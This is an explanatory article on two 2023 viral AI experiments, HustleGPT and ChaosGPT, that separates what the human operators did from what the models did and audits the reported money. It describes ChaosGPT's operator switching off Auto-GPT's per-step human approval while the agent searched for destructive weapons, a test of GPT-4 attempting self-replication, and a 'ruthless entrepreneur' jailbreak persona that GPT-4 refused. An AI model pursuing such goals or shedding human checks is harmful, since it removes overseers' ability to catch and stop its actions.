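# HustleGPT and ChaosGPT: what the humans did in two viral AI experiments of 2023

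## The two experiments and the technology behind them

The HustleGPT experiment tried to have an AI system run a business on a starting budget of $100. Its operator (the person who sets up an AI system, gives it its goal and can stop it) was Jackson Greathouse Fall, a brand designer and writer in Oklahoma City. On 15 March 2023 he told GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI had released the day before, to turn the money into as much as possible, and he agreed to carry out its instructions himself. The result was a website about eco-friendly products called Green Gadget Guru. Fall's Twitter following grew from fewer than 4,000 to more than 96,000 by 19 March, according to Mollman's *OpenAI GPT-4 users win followers by sharing how they’re using it* (2023) in Fortune. Strangers sent him money for stakes in the company. After a month the business had $130 in revenue and no product sales, according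 to *How to use AI to bootstrap* (2023), an interview on the website of Mercury, a fintech company. Some months later the Green Gadget Guru website returned only an error page.

In early April 2023, an anonymous programmer started ChaosGPT, an AI program with the goals of destroying humanity, dominating the world, causing chaos, controlling people through manipulation, and attaining immortality. It was a modified copy of Auto-GPT, open-source software released the previous week that lets a language model act without a new human message at each step. In a screen recording posted to YouTube on 5 April, ChaosGPT searched Google for the most destructive weapons, started a second AI program to help with the research, and wrote tweets. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* reported that its only effect on the world had been two tweets and 19 followers. Vice's follow-up,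 *AI Tasked With ‘Destroying Humanity’ Now ‘Working on Control Over Humanity’*, reported about 2,600 followers.

Both stories spread as accounts of AI systems that gained money or an audience by themselves. Boing Boing (2023) credited GPT-4 with creating a business and designing its website and logo within two days, although it also said Fall did anything the model told him to. Mercury wrote that HustleGPT, the role Fall gave GPT-4, had raised the investors' money. Whether these descriptions are accurate depends on who did what at each step, which in turn depends on the kind of software each operator was using.

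### GPT-4 at its release

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company first trained the model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a document, then adjusted it with human feedback so that its answers came closer to what people wanted. The model accepts text, with or without images, and produces text, but at launch the public could use only the text version. Its exam results drew much of the attention. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%.

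A prompt is the text that a person gives a language model to act on, such as a question, a document to summarise, or a part to play. Fall's prompt gave GPT-4 the part of an entrepreneurial AI with $100 and a human counterpart. This made GPT-4 likely to write a plan for making money, addressed to someone who had promised to follow it. The prompt did not create a separate system or open a bank account.

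Some of GPT-4's limits matter directly for running a business. On the model's release page, OpenAI warned that it made up facts, did not learn from experience, and lacked most knowledge of events after September 2021. The standard version for developers could handle 8,192 tokens at a time, roughly a dozen pages. GPT-4 therefore could not find out today's price for a web address or the balance of Fall's account unless it received them as text. This is why Fall promised in the prompt to report the current cash total.

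People could use the model in two ways. ChatGPT Plus subscribers could type messages to it and read the replies, up to a usage cap. Developers could join a waitlist for the API, which lets a program send text to the model and get text back for a fee per token. In ChatGPT, a person reads the model's answer and decides what to do about it, whereas with the API, a program can do this instead.

### Chatbots and agents

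A chatbot is a language model that answers messages and can do nothing outside the conversation. *What is AutoGPT?*, Belcic's explainer for IBM, says that ChatGPT returns a response and then waits for the user's next prompt. If the response contains a plan, a person has to carry it out.

An agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that it can act without a new human message at each step. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), at the research organisation METR, built their test agents by combining language models with tools. The model only produces text. A surrounding program sends it the goal, a list of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes an action in a fixed format, and the program extracts the action from the text, executes it, adds the result to the record and sends everything back. The cycle repeats until the model's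 output marks the task as finished or someone stops it.

Such loops existed at GPT-4's release. OpenAI's system card for the model, a document on its risks, included an example in which a tester gave an early GPT-4 tools for searching the chemical literature, looking up molecules, sending email and placing orders. The task was to find a compound similar to the leukaemia drug Dasatinib and buy it. Early in the run, the model passed a compound's name to a tool that accepted only a chemical notation. The tool returned an error, and the model then called the look-up tool to get the notation. With a chatbot, the user would have had to notice the error and type it into the chat. A person did get involved at the end, when the tester tried to order one of the proposed chemicals and, according to a footnote by OpenAI, had to give the supplier a university or laboratory address.

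The same document covers a test much closer to Fall's idea, conducted before Fall tried GPT-4 as a chatbot. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, put GPT-4 in a loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. The researchers wanted to know whether such a program, with a small amount of money and a cloud computing account, could make more money and copy itself to other machines. They found, preliminarily, that GPT-4 was ineffective at this. They had tested early versions of the model without any extra training for the task, so the result does not show what the released version could do.

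Buying a domain name, a site's web address, illustrates the difference. Suppose the budget is $10 and the first name the model produces costs more.

| Step | With a chatbot | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | The person opens a chat window and types the budget and the purpose of the site. | The person writes the goal, connects the program to a domain seller and supplies a means of payment. |
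| First name | The model's reply contains a name. | The model's output contains a command to check a name. |
| Price check | The person looks the name up and types back that it costs too much. | The program runs the check and returns the price to the model. |
| Second name | The model's reply contains another name, and the person looks that up too. | The model's output contains another command, and the program runs it. |
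| Payment | The person decides to go ahead, enters card details and pays. | The model's output contains a purchase command, and the program places the order. |
| Afterwards | The person reports the new balance to the model, or forgets to. | The program adds the receipt to the record and starts the next cycle. |

The chatbot column is close to what happened on the first day of the HustleGPT experiment. According to the Twitter thread in which Fall (2023) documented the project, GPT-4 first suggested a .com address that was over budget, and he ended up paying $8.16 for greengadgetguru.com. The agent column is hypothetical and assumes that someone has built every tool the agent needs. Without a purchase tool, the model can still produce purchase commands, but the program can't execute them and can only return an error.

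In the agent column, most of the human work moves to the start, where the operator chooses the goal, the tools and whose money is at stake. The operator may also keep a veto. By default, Auto-GPT waited for human approval after each action, but ChaosGPT's operator removed that check by running it in "continuous mode". The operator gives up the chance to catch mistakes along the way. Belcic notes that Auto-GPT can hallucinate and then act on the hallucination in later steps. A person paying by credit card will usually notice a wrong price, though not always.

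### Where the two cases fall

In the HustleGPT experiment, a person carried out a chatbot's instructions. Fall was open about this. He introduced himself in his first tweet as GPT-4's "human liaison", and he told Mercury that he wanted to put the robot in charge and act as its servant. But GPT-4 could not inspect his work. All its information about Green Gadget Guru, from the state of the website to the offers from investors, came from messages that Fall chose to write.

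ChaosGPT was an agent that could browse the web, read and save files, talk to other GPT agents and execute code, according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*. Vice's reports add that it could post on Twitter. None of these tools gave it access to a weapon or a bank account. Executing code is potentially a broad power, because so much of the world can be reached from a computer, but neither outlet describes ChaosGPT using it.

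Neither case fully fits the label "GPT-4 agent", which is often applied to one or the other. Fall used GPT-4, but not as an agent. The Decoder reports that ChaosGPT, which was an agent, ran on GPT-3.5, the model that had scored near the bottom on the bar exam. If that is right, the recording is poor evidence of what the best model of April 2023 could do in a loop. Other outlets linked ChaosGPT to GPT-4, apparently following Auto-GPT's own description.

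### The surviving record

Most of what we know about the HustleGPT experiment comes from Fall, through his thread, which survives in copies, and his interview with Mercury, which presented his case as a lesson for other founders. Only he saw the full exchange with GPT-4, and he chose which parts to make public. He also had an audience and investors to keep interested while he was writing. His account becomes sparse early. The Hustle's *What happened with HustleGPT* reports that he promised daily updates for 30 days, but when Dupré revisited the project for Futurism in *Remember That Guy Who Gave ChatGPT $100 to Start a Business?*, Fall had posted nothing on Twitter or Instagram since May.

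The money figures also come from Fall, and no independent accounts support them. Mercury gives $1,378.84 as the sum HustleGPT raised in a single day, but in Fall's thread the same number is "cash on hand", a running balance that includes his own $100. When Futurism asked him about his revenue claim in late March, he answered that more updates would come soon.

Follower counts are more reliable, since anyone could check them at the time, and several outlets did. The Decoder also reported that Fall gained more than 100,000 followers within days, though the count doesn't show why people followed.

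The screen recording of ChaosGPT is better evidence than a memoir, because it shows the program's actions along with the text the model produced to justify each one. Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet culture, reported that the video had over 119,000 views in its first week. But the operator made the video for YouTube, decided where it began and ended, and may have edited it or left out other, duller runs. The README of *Auto-GPT*, the guide that comes with the software, mentions a folder of activity and error logs, which would help settle these doubts if the operator kept them. The press worked from the video and the Twitter account. Neither Vice nor The Decoder explains what the operator had changed in the Auto-GPT code.

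Many of the numerous press accounts repeat the operators' posts or other press accounts, as their errors show. Outlook Business wrote that ChaosGPT had "reportedly" been made with "OpenAI's Auto-GPT", though an independent developer, Toran Bruce Richards, created that software. A caption in Greek Reporter's *AI Bot, ChaosGPT, Tweets out Plans to ‘Destroy Humanity’* described the program as an altered version of ChatGPT. The Decoder introduced Fall's prompt with the words "is said to have been this" and got the name HustleGPT wrong. Agreement among such articles adds little, since five of them may rest on a single tweet. Dupré's account is more useful because she looked at the website herself while it was still up. She found blog posts made of placeholder text and the same picture of a green shirt on every product category.

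## Fall's own account of HustleGPT, step by step

### The prompt and its drafts

In at least three interviews within five weeks of the first tweet, Fall explained how he arrived at his prompt, and his accounts do not fully agree. The entrepreneur Greg Isenberg conducted the earliest of these interviews for his show, The Startup Ideas Podcast, about two days after the tweet. *HustleGPT* (Concha, 2023), published on the technology site HackerNoon on 27 March, contains another account. The interview with Mercury followed on 17 April.

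In Concha's version, the project started as a joke. Fall and a colleague were trying to get GPT-4 past its usual restrictions. Fall told it that it was HustleGPT, a "maniacal and ruthless entrepreneur" with $100, no moral compass and no fear of the law, and asked how it would take over the world. GPT-4 refused, which Concha thinks was probably due to OpenAI's efforts to limit harmful requests.

Fall then wrote a version in which HustleGPT was kind and benevolent and wanted to make money without doing anything illegal. This time GPT-4 produced a plan for Fall to buy a used lawnmower on Facebook Marketplace for $50, print flyers and mow lawns for people in his area. He told Isenberg that he stopped the model there because he wanted to stay behind his computer. He added "No manual labor" to the prompt.

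The lawnmower idea was reasonable, because a person with a $50 mower can charge a neighbour the same week, whereas a new website earns nothing until strangers find it. Fall turned the plan down because he did not want to do the work, which limited GPT-4 to businesses he could run from a desk.

The final prompt, which Mollman printed in full, is six sentences long. It casts GPT-4 as HustleGPT, with a budget of $100 and the single goal of making that sum grow as much and as quickly as it can within the law. It describes Fall as the model's "human counterpart" and its link to the physical world. Fall promises to do everything the model says and to report the cash total, and the last sentence rules out manual labour. The prompt sets no deadline. It also does not mention Fall's trade, his Twitter account or his plan to publish the exchange, so GPT-4 could not take an audience into account when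 it answered.

On the podcast, Fall didn't mention a villain. In that account, the ban on lawbreaking was there from the start, and the idea came out of a chat with a friend. Mercury's version includes the villain but not the lawnmower, and the villain's aim is to turn $100 into as much money as possible by any means, not to take over the world. Only Concha's version includes both the refusal and the lawnmower. Fall was probably quoting his drafts from memory, so their exact wording is not very reliable. The wording of the final prompt is more reliable because he attached a screenshot of it to the first tweet.

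One of the differences affects how to read the experiment. Fall said on the podcast that he objected to the lawnmower in the middle of the conversation and GPT-4 changed course. In Concha's account, he added the ban to a new prompt. In both versions, the website that the public watched him build was at least GPT-4's second answer to what to do with $100.

### Building Green Gadget Guru

Business Insider's *A Guy Is Using ChatGPT to Turn $100 Into a Business* (2023), which drew on Fall's tweets and an email from him, describes a new plan with four steps. Fall would buy a domain name and hosting for about $15. He would use the other $85 to set up an affiliate site, which promotes other companies' products and earns a commission on sales. He would then share the site's articles on social media and, finally, bring in visitors from search engines.

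GPT-4 told Fall to pick a profitable niche with little competition for the site, such as speciality kitchen gadgets or unusual pet supplies. Fall told Isenberg that he handed the choice back to the model, saying it was in charge and should choose the niche and the name. It chose eco-friendly products and, after a false start, the name Green Gadget Guru.

Business Insider instead reported that Fall "went with" eco-friendly products after seeing the list, which suggests the choice was his. The two accounts are compatible if GPT-4 proposed the theme and Fall accepted it. On the podcast, Fall said both "we landed on" and "it landed on". Only he saw the exchange, but he also had the most to gain from a story in which the model was in charge.

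Fall found that the first domain name, EcoFriendlyFinds.com, cost $848. GPT-4 had allowed roughly $10, so it suggested greengadgetguru.com instead.

Fall (2023) wrote in his thread that he asked GPT-4 for a logo prompt for DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, and entered the result word for word, although as a branding designer he could hardly keep from telling GPT-4 that this was a bad idea. He told Isenberg on the podcast that the prompt was too long and descriptive, with a gear for the gadgets, a leaf for the environment and a set of colours, and that he simply picked the first image. The podcast account ends there, but in the thread Fall also showed the finished logo, which he had drawn himself in Illustrator, a professional drawing program, keeping as close to the generated concept as he could. Landymore, in *Man Starts Business With Only $100 By Doing What ChatGPT Tells Him*, credited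 DALL-E with a "more than serviceable" logo and did not mention the redrawing.

For the website, Fall told GPT-4 to be as verbose as possible about content and layout, which left fewer decisions to him. GPT-4 specified a logo in the top left corner, a full-width background and a five-column grid of cards for the product categories. Fall then had to turn this description into a working page. He gave Isenberg an example of the work left to him, from another site he had been working on. GPT-4 wrote the code to connect that site to Spotify, and the job took ten minutes, but the model could not log in to his account, insert the code, test it or publish the result.

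GPT-4 also wrote the first article, about ten eco-friendly kitchen gadgets. Fall was impressed that it named real products, including a brand of reusable metal straws. The cover picture came from Midjourney, another image generator. Fall must have operated Midjourney, since GPT-4 produced only text, although Windows Central's *ChatGPT tried to run a business... it failed* (2023) later said that the chatbot had done so.

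When the site went live, Fall wrote in the thread that there was still a lot to do, "but the robot told me to publish". Business Insider again attributes the decision to Fall, who supposedly launched early to get publicity. The thread is the better source here because Fall wrote it as the events happened, while the article came out days later. Fall may have had both motives.

Business Insider also reported that Fall carried out all four steps in one day. Descriptions of the site from the following weeks do not support this.

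| GPT-4's step | What Fall did |
|---|---|
| Buy a domain name and hosting. | He bought both on the first day. |
| Set up an affiliate site and research programmes that pay high commissions. | He built a site. Dupré saw no affiliate links on it. |
| Share articles and reviews on platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and Reddit, and spend $40 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements. | He reported his progress on Twitter. His cash statement for the first day lists no advertising costs. |
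| Draw visitors from search engines with suitable blog posts. | He published one article. The Decoder found mostly placeholder text on the rest of the site. |

Fall did the things that took minutes and a few dollars. The rest would have taken longer, because he would have had to apply to affiliate programmes, write dozens of articles and wait for them to appear in search results. For example, the site had the five-column grid GPT-4 had specified, with five categories from electronics to kitchen, but visitors could not click through to any products. The green shirt pictured on every category was probably a stock image that nobody had replaced, since the site had no clothing section.

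### The audience and the new goal

Fall had ended his first tweet with an invitation to "follow along", and so many people did that by the second day the audience mattered more to the project than the website. GPT-4 had not suggested the thread or the invitation. Fall told Isenberg that he had written the invitation for his friends on Twitter and had not planned for the tweet to go viral.

Know Your Meme's *HustleGPT* records a reply from 16 March in which a user pointed out that the thread was not HustleGPT's idea and was apparently Fall's main source of income, and concluded that this made the whole thing meaningless. The objection is right about the cash total, which no longer measured how good GPT-4's business plan was once strangers offered money because they enjoyed the thread. But "meaningless" is too strong, since people could still judge GPT-4's suggestions one by one.

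Fall partly agreed. He told Isenberg that he had wanted to see GPT-4 spend its money down to the last $10 and get "really scrappy", and that he had been ready to go to garage sales for it. That would have been a cleaner experiment, but the plan ended when people began to send money.

The new target was Fall's idea too. On 16 March he tweeted that he had given HustleGPT a "formal challenge" to reach $100,000 in cash on hand as quickly as possible. Investors' money counts as cash on hand just as sales do, so the challenge could be met without a single customer. GPT-4 replied with three proposals, which Windows Central reproduces:

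- hire people to write for the website
- look into dropshipping, which means selling goods that a supplier sends directly to the customer
- develop a software product that customers pay for by subscription

The Decoder said that such broad suggestions did not necessarily require an AI. Fall was more impressed by the suggestion of peer-to-peer lending, in which people lend money directly to one another. He told Mercury that he would never have thought of it, and that a human chief executive might not bother with such small returns, whereas GPT-4 treated 50 cents as progress. Of these ideas, only the hiring seems to have gone ahead.

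Fall came closest to merely relaying messages when strangers made him offers. He told Isenberg that he would never make a decision himself and would send every offer, including those from investors, to GPT-4 to negotiate. As an example, he described asking a freelance web developer for a quote. The developer replied that he would rather have equity or a share of the profits, and Fall passed this on. GPT-4 answered at some length that one to two percent would be fair. Fall liked to tell the model to limit its prose, meaning that it should stop talking and decide, and it then offered 1.5% of revenue with a one-year vesting cliff, under which the developer would get nothing if he left within the year. The developer said he had been thinking of 2%, and accepted.

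Fall took this as a sign that GPT-4 knew what start-ups commonly offer. That may be right, though 1.5% is also the middle of the range GPT-4 had given a moment earlier. The share was worth almost nothing as pay, since 1.5% of the $130 the business had taken in after a month is $1.95. Someone who joined in March 2023 would have had to stay until March 2024 to collect it, and the website stopped working long before then.

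CNN contacted Fall a few days after the first tweet and invited him to talk about the experiment live. He asked GPT-4 what to say. According to Mercury, it told him to use the airtime to recruit a web designer to finish the site and a content writer for the blog. In *HustleGPT and a 1000 Star Repo*, AI Co-Founded recalls that GPT-4 gave Fall a list of talking points and advice on how to engage with the new followers. AI Co-Founded is the name used by a software developer who followed the project and kept a public list of similar attempts.

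This was sensible advice, and probably GPT-4's best use of the publicity. But it depended on Fall. His thread, which GPT-4 had no information about until he mentioned it, had attracted CNN's attention. He also thought to ask for advice, and he was the one who went on television. Fall joked to Mercury that AI was "kind of creating jobs out here".

It is unclear how many freelancers Fall hired. AI Co-Founded dates the first ones to the second day, before the CNN interview, and adds drily that they filled the site with placeholder text. Know Your Meme counts two freelance content writers by 19 March, in an entry that its editors had not yet confirmed. Speaking to Isenberg, Fall mentioned only one freelancer, the web developer. GPT-4 recommended hiring, and Fall had to find the people and deal with them.

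Fall also had a human adviser in Isenberg, a friend who had gone viral before and had bought an advertisement in the thread. Isenberg says that Fall rang him the evening before they recorded the podcast and listed things he could do, such as setting up a chat community. Isenberg told him to slow down and work out what he wanted. He advised Fall to become known for the overlap between design and AI, and to move his followers from Twitter to a channel of his own as fast as possible, in case Twitter changed its algorithm. Fall said in the recording that the conversation had let him make sense of the situation for the first time in 48 hours. He then announced his plan for 30 days of daily updates. Fall consulted GPT-4 on decisions about Green Gadget Guru, but it does not come up in this account of how he planned his own future.

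### Makeshift and the rival Discord

Within days of the first tweet, Fall announced Makeshift, an online community for people who wanted to build things with AI and share their progress. Mercury reports that he came up with it without ChatGPT's help. He had noticed that many people without technical skills had ideas they could now try out. An early investor in Green Gadget Guru, known as MashedPotato, took charge of Makeshift's communications.

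In Green Gadget Guru, Fall had cast ChatGPT as the boss and himself as the servant. The model had a much smaller role in Makeshift, the project he cared about more. The Makeshift team made the decisions, though they often asked ChatGPT for its view. They also gave it their meeting notes and asked whether they had missed any action points.

The community used Discord, a group chat platform. Know Your Meme reports that Fall opened a Discord server on 17 March and charged $5 for entry, which at least one follower found tacky. A month later, Mercury described Makeshift as free to join. Fall may have dropped the fee, or these may have been two different servers.

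By April, a consultant named Dave Craige was running a second Discord server under the name HustleGPT and calling it the official one. The Hustle reports Craige's claim that he had approached Fall about such a server, and that he soon banned Fall from it for allegedly trying to disrupt the community and damage Craige's reputation. The article does not include Fall's side, so only Craige's account of the reasons for the ban is available. In mid-April, Craige's server had about 5,200 members and Fall's server, Makeshift, had about 3,500.

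### How the project ended

Fall's daily updates did not last. When Dupré asked him about the website toward the end of March, he called it an "AI directed website moving at human speed". He also pointed her to a tweet in which he had admitted that switching between tasks several times a day had worn him out. This explanation is believable, because GPT-4 could produce a month's worth of instructions in a minute and Fall was one person with a branding studio to run, thousands of new followers and a Discord server.

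On 12 April, four weeks after the first tweet, he announced that he would put his other work ahead of HustleGPT and directed his followers to Discord for further news. The Hustle reports that many followers were angry and accused him of grifting. Fall had used the word jokingly on the first day, when he asked GPT-4 for a message to everyone on Twitter, found the concern for the planet in its reply unconvincing and commented that "the grift is real".

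Mercury's interview came out five days after the announcement and sounds more hopeful. It says Fall was still working on Green Gadget Guru with a group of part-time helpers, mentions one active partnership, and reports that he now spent more time with Makeshift than on Twitter. The Hustle looked at the website around the same time and found the original kitchen article and placeholder text. Dupré, in her later article, remembered only placeholder text. By either account, nobody had added anything substantial since the first day.

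Dupré wrote to Fall again after the site went offline, but he had not replied by the time she published. She thought he was a good salesman who went far more viral than he expected, then failed to follow through because he lost interest or felt overwhelmed. She did not think he was malicious.

No account describes GPT-4 recommending that Fall stop. Fall had instructed it to make as much money as possible, and he never reported withdrawing that instruction. But once he stopped sending it messages, HustleGPT had no further part in the business, and the project was over whether or not the plan was any good.

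### Following orders and "the illusion of free rein"

Fall described his role in two ways that are hard to reconcile. He told Mercury that he had set out to follow GPT-4's instructions "to a T", with as little human bias or interference as possible. But he told Concha that he was wording his prompts to be hands-off and to give the model "the illusion of free rein" and control over the project, which implies that Fall kept control himself.

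The remark is less damning in context, because Fall was explaining how he avoided leading questions. GPT-4 readily treats a hint as a request, so a person who asks whether the site might look good in green will probably get a green site. Concha reports that Fall tried to keep such hints out of his messages so that the ideas would come from the model. He may have meant only that he gave GPT-4 a sense of freedom, and chose an unfortunate word for it.

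Even a neutral question determines what the answer will be about. GPT-4 could decide where to put the logo because Fall asked about the layout, but it could not compare the affiliate site with a Twitter thread because he hadn't given it that option. Business Insider reports that the instruction to launch Green Gadget Guru came only after "a number of subsequent queries", each of which gave Fall a chance to influence the result. Landymore objected early on that Fall, as a brand designer, at least knew what questions to ask. Fall came close to conceding the point a month later, when he told Mercury that his knowledge of the basic building blocks of a product and a business had been valuable.

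GPT-4's agreeableness makes the problem worse, because a boss who agrees to almost any request places few limits on his employee. Fall told Isenberg that the model does not say no to anything. He was exaggerating, since it had refused to play his villain, but in his experience it agreed to almost anything legal. When AI Co-Founded tried the same experiment, GPT-4 first suggested a shop for basketballs and jerseys, then readily accepted the writer's idea of selling programming lessons. GPT-4 therefore stayed in charge only as long as Fall chose to hold back.

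Fall did defer to GPT-4 in several places. He typed in a logo prompt that he considered bad, put an unfinished website online under his own name and let GPT-4 set another man's pay. These were small decisions that he could carry out at once. He overruled the model when an instruction would have required physical work, and improved on its instructions when the result would have embarrassed him as a designer. When the plan called for months of dull labour, he moved on to something else. He treated GPT-4's instructions roughly as people treat advice, and his promise to do everything it said made little difference.

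In First Class Founders' *HustleGPT*, another podcast interview, Fall said that writing prompts made him feel as if he were in Harry Potter, "casting spells". The comparison is odd for a servant to make, because the person who casts a spell decides what it is for. He was more exact with Isenberg. He said that HustleGPT could not take any real action itself and that everything it proposed still had to go through him.

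## HustleGPT's money: what was raised, earned and spent

Fall handled all the money in the HustleGPT experiment. Four of the "cash on hand" balances he announced survive, and the differences between them give a rough record of money coming in and going out.

| Date (March 2023) | Entry | Change | Cash on hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Fall's own money | +$100.00 | $100.00 |
| 15 | Domain name | −$8.16 | $91.84 |
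| 15 | Website hosting | −$28.00 | $63.84 |
| 15 | First investor | +$100.00 | $163.84 |
| 16 | Unexplained | +$715.00 | $878.84 |
| 16 | Investor who received 2% | +$500.00 | $1,378.84 |
| By 18 | Unexplained | +$6,410.00 | $7,788.84 |

The balances up to 16 March come from Fall's thread. The last one comes from The Asia Business Daily's *What Happened When I Told GPT-4, "Here's $100, Go Make Money"*, which dates it to 18 March. The sums Fall itemised add up, but he itemised very little. If the domain name and hosting were his only costs, other people had sent him $7,725 by 18 March, and the ledger accounts for only $600 of that.

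All four balances end in 84 cents, so every change after the first day was a whole number of dollars. Many payment services keep a percentage of each payment, which would probably have changed the cents in a real account. Fall may have been adding up the round sums people sent him instead of copying the balance from a bank statement.

The sources also differ slightly on the cost of hosting. Fall's first-day statement puts it at $28, but The Asia Business Daily and Landymore give $29, which left $62.84 of the original $100. If it was $29, the first-day total should have been $162.84, and all the later balances are a dollar too high.

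GPT-4 divided the $62.84 into $40 for Facebook and Instagram advertisements and a reserve of $22.84. In a tweet that The Decoder embedded, Fall wrote that "we will allocate exactly $40 USD" to the advertisements. But if he had paid that day, the first-day total would have been $123.84. Windows Central lists the advertisements among the first day's spending in its summary, but later in the article reports only that GPT-4 told Fall to buy them. He could have paid later, since the unexplained entries may include small costs.

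### The $25,000 valuation

After the investor paid $500 for 2% of the company, Fall announced that the company was worth $25,000, fifty times the $500.

The $25,000 valuation was based on one person paying $500 for 2% of the business. Start-ups calculate their valuations in the same way, but the price usually comes from investors who have examined the business and are risking a lot of money. Nobody had offered to buy the other 98% at the same rate, and the buyer may have paid mainly for the fun of having a part in a viral experiment. The business owned $1,378.84 in cash, a web address and a website with one article, so the other $23,600 or so of the valuation was a guess about its future.

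The first investor, MashedPotato, got very different terms, paying $100 for 4% of the revenue, according to Mercury. This is probably the $100 in the first-day statement. By Fall's method, those terms imply a value of $2,500, so the company's valuation rose tenfold in about a day, though it had not sold any products. During that time, its audience grew and more people wanted to join in.

A 4% share of revenue also differs from a 4% stake in the company. It entitles the holder to four cents from each dollar of sales, but not to a claim on the company's cash or a cut if somebody buys it. On the $130 in revenue that the business eventually reported, MashedPotato's share would have been $5.20. The business needed $2,500 in revenue for him to get his $100 back.

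Fall did not say in his thread what the $500 investor owned 2% of. If it was revenue again, the $25,000 is the amount the business would have had to take in before that investor recovered his money, not a valuation.

### Investments, donations or entry fees

Mercury treated $1,378.84 as the amount raised in a day, but that total included the $63.84 left of Fall's own money. Other people had therefore sent him $1,315 by then, and some of that may have been payment for advertising.

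Mercury also wrote that Fall never took funding again. This claim is harder to judge, because cash on hand rose by another $6,410 over the next two days. Stone (2023), in the New Statesman article *Who's really making money from HustleGPT?*, wrote that the business had attracted more than $7,000 in investment. The Hustle, citing Mashable, reported that Fall said he had received about $7,800 from investors. Dupré called a similar sum donations, and Windows Central used both terms. AI Co-Founded put the word "investment" in quotation marks.

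The choice between "investment" and "donation" matters because an investor is owed something in return and a donor is not. It is hard to tell from the articles which word is right, because they appear to rely on the same announced balance, which includes at least some money that was neither.

Mercury's version has some support in the thread, where Fall wrote on 16 March that he would take no more investors unless the terms were "highly favorable". He could still accept good offers, though, and the publicity was bringing in plenty. Mercury was also presenting him as a founder who had bootstrapped his company, which normally means building it with little or no outside money, and another $6,410 from investors would have undermined that description.

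If Fall did stop taking investment, the $6,410 most likely came from his Discord server. From 17 March he sold entry for $5 on the sales platform Gumroad, and Know Your Meme reports that over 1,000 people quickly joined. On 19 March he tweeted that the server had 1,501 members. The $6,410 would equal 1,282 entry fees, which fits the dates and the membership figures.

This is conjecture, as no source says that the fees went into the balance. The fit is also weaker evidence than it looks, because any sum ending in 0 or 5 can be divided into $5 payments, and investors tend to send round amounts too. The roughly 250 Discord members Fall had mentioned on The Startup Ideas Podcast may have joined before he introduced the fee. Gumroad's charges would also have reduced the income from the fees.

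A bigger difficulty is that the tweet announcing 1,501 members also gave the revenue as $130. Entry fees are revenue, so 1,282 of them should have put the total in the thousands. Fall would have had to count the fees in his cash but not in his revenue. He might have done that if he thought of the Discord server as separate from Green Gadget Guru, but then it would have made more sense to leave the fees out of both figures. It seems most likely that the cash was a mixture of investments and fees.

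The membership fees may have exceeded the last announced balance. Unita, a directory of online communities, lists the HustleGPT server with a one-time fee of $5, more than 1,900 members and Fall as its founder. If every member paid, the total would be more than $9,500 before charges. But Dave Craige also ran a server under that name, and it is unclear from the directory or The Hustle who collected the money.

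### The $65 advertisement

One payment is much better documented because the buyer, Greg Isenberg, talked about it on his podcast. Isenberg had known Fall since 2014, when Fall was a teenager sharing a house in San Francisco. Two of Fall's housemates had worked for Isenberg, and they later made Fall the third co-founder of their cryptocurrency company.

On 16 March, Fall wrote in the thread that GPT-4 had "agreed to allow" him to promote a sustainable company in an advertisement. This suggests that Fall or a prospective customer had the idea of selling space, and that Fall asked GPT-4 for permission. Jordan Mix, who runs a newsletter for Isenberg's company Late Checkout, gives a different account in Passionfroot's *How to Unlock the Power of Online Communities with Jordan Mix*. He says ChatGPT told Fall "to buy an ad placement for his product", which Fall then offered on Twitter. Mix was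 not part of the exchange and may have confused the advertisement Fall sold with the ones GPT-4 had told him to buy.

Isenberg saw in the thread that Fall was considering a $65 advertisement. He replied with finished ad text saying that Green Gadget Guru "loves" You Probably Need A Robot, the newsletter and online community that Mix runs. Both are about using AI to get more work done and have nothing to do with sustainable products. Fall asked GPT-4, which approved, and Isenberg immediately sent the $65 through Venmo, a payment app.

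It was after ten at night. Isenberg recalls telling his girlfriend that Fall would probably forget to post the advertisement, and that he wouldn't mind because he and Fall knew each other from years ago. Fall did post it, labelled "Robot approved". On the podcast, Fall told Isenberg that he would probably have posted it anyway, and thought he had done so before checking for the payment.

The best-documented sale in the experiment was close to a favour between friends. Isenberg chose the product and wrote the text, Fall had the audience, and the only thing needed from GPT-4 was approval. Fall's "anyway" seems to refer to the money, so he may still have wanted that approval, but he does not say what he would have done without it.

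The advertisement was also very cheap. Isenberg says it got 2,400 likes and millions of views and brought thousands of people to his community. Mix likewise mentions thousands of newsletter subscribers and thousands of Discord members. Even if only 2,000 people joined, Isenberg paid about three cents for each. Late Checkout later offered these followers a course, apparently for $199, and one sale would have covered the cost of the advertisement three times.

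Both men have a reason to make the deal sound good, and Isenberg's Twitter following also helped the newsletter. Still, $65 was too low a price for a business meant only to make money. Fall's direct messages were "flooded" at the time, so he could have asked several advertisers to bid. Neither man's account suggests that GPT-4 questioned the price.

### What the business earned

HustleGPT made very little from sales. Fall reported $130 in revenue on 19 March. Landymore gives $109 "as of Tuesday" (21 March), but The Hustle and Windows Central both give $130 by 22 March. A refund could explain the temporary drop. Landymore may instead have subtracted a cost, since he writes that the operation "netted" the money, but none of the known costs comes to $21. It is just as likely that Fall or Landymore made a mistake.

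Mercury still put revenue at $130 on 17 April, and said it came "mostly" from promoted tweets. This partly explains how a site without affiliate links or advertisements could have any revenue, which Dupré had wondered about. Isenberg's $65 is half of $130, so Fall may have sold two advertisements at the same price, perhaps including one to the sustainable company he had mentioned. However, the surviving copy of the thread contains only Isenberg's advertisement, and "mostly" implies that some of the revenue came from elsewhere.

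| Kind of money | Amount | What people were paying for |
|---|---|---|
| Product sales and affiliate commissions | None reported | The business GPT-4 had planned |
| Revenue, mostly from promoted tweets | $130 | Access to Fall's Twitter audience |
| Investments that Fall itemised | $600 | A stake in the business, or a part in the experiment |
| Discord entry fees | Unknown | A place in a community of people trying the same thing |

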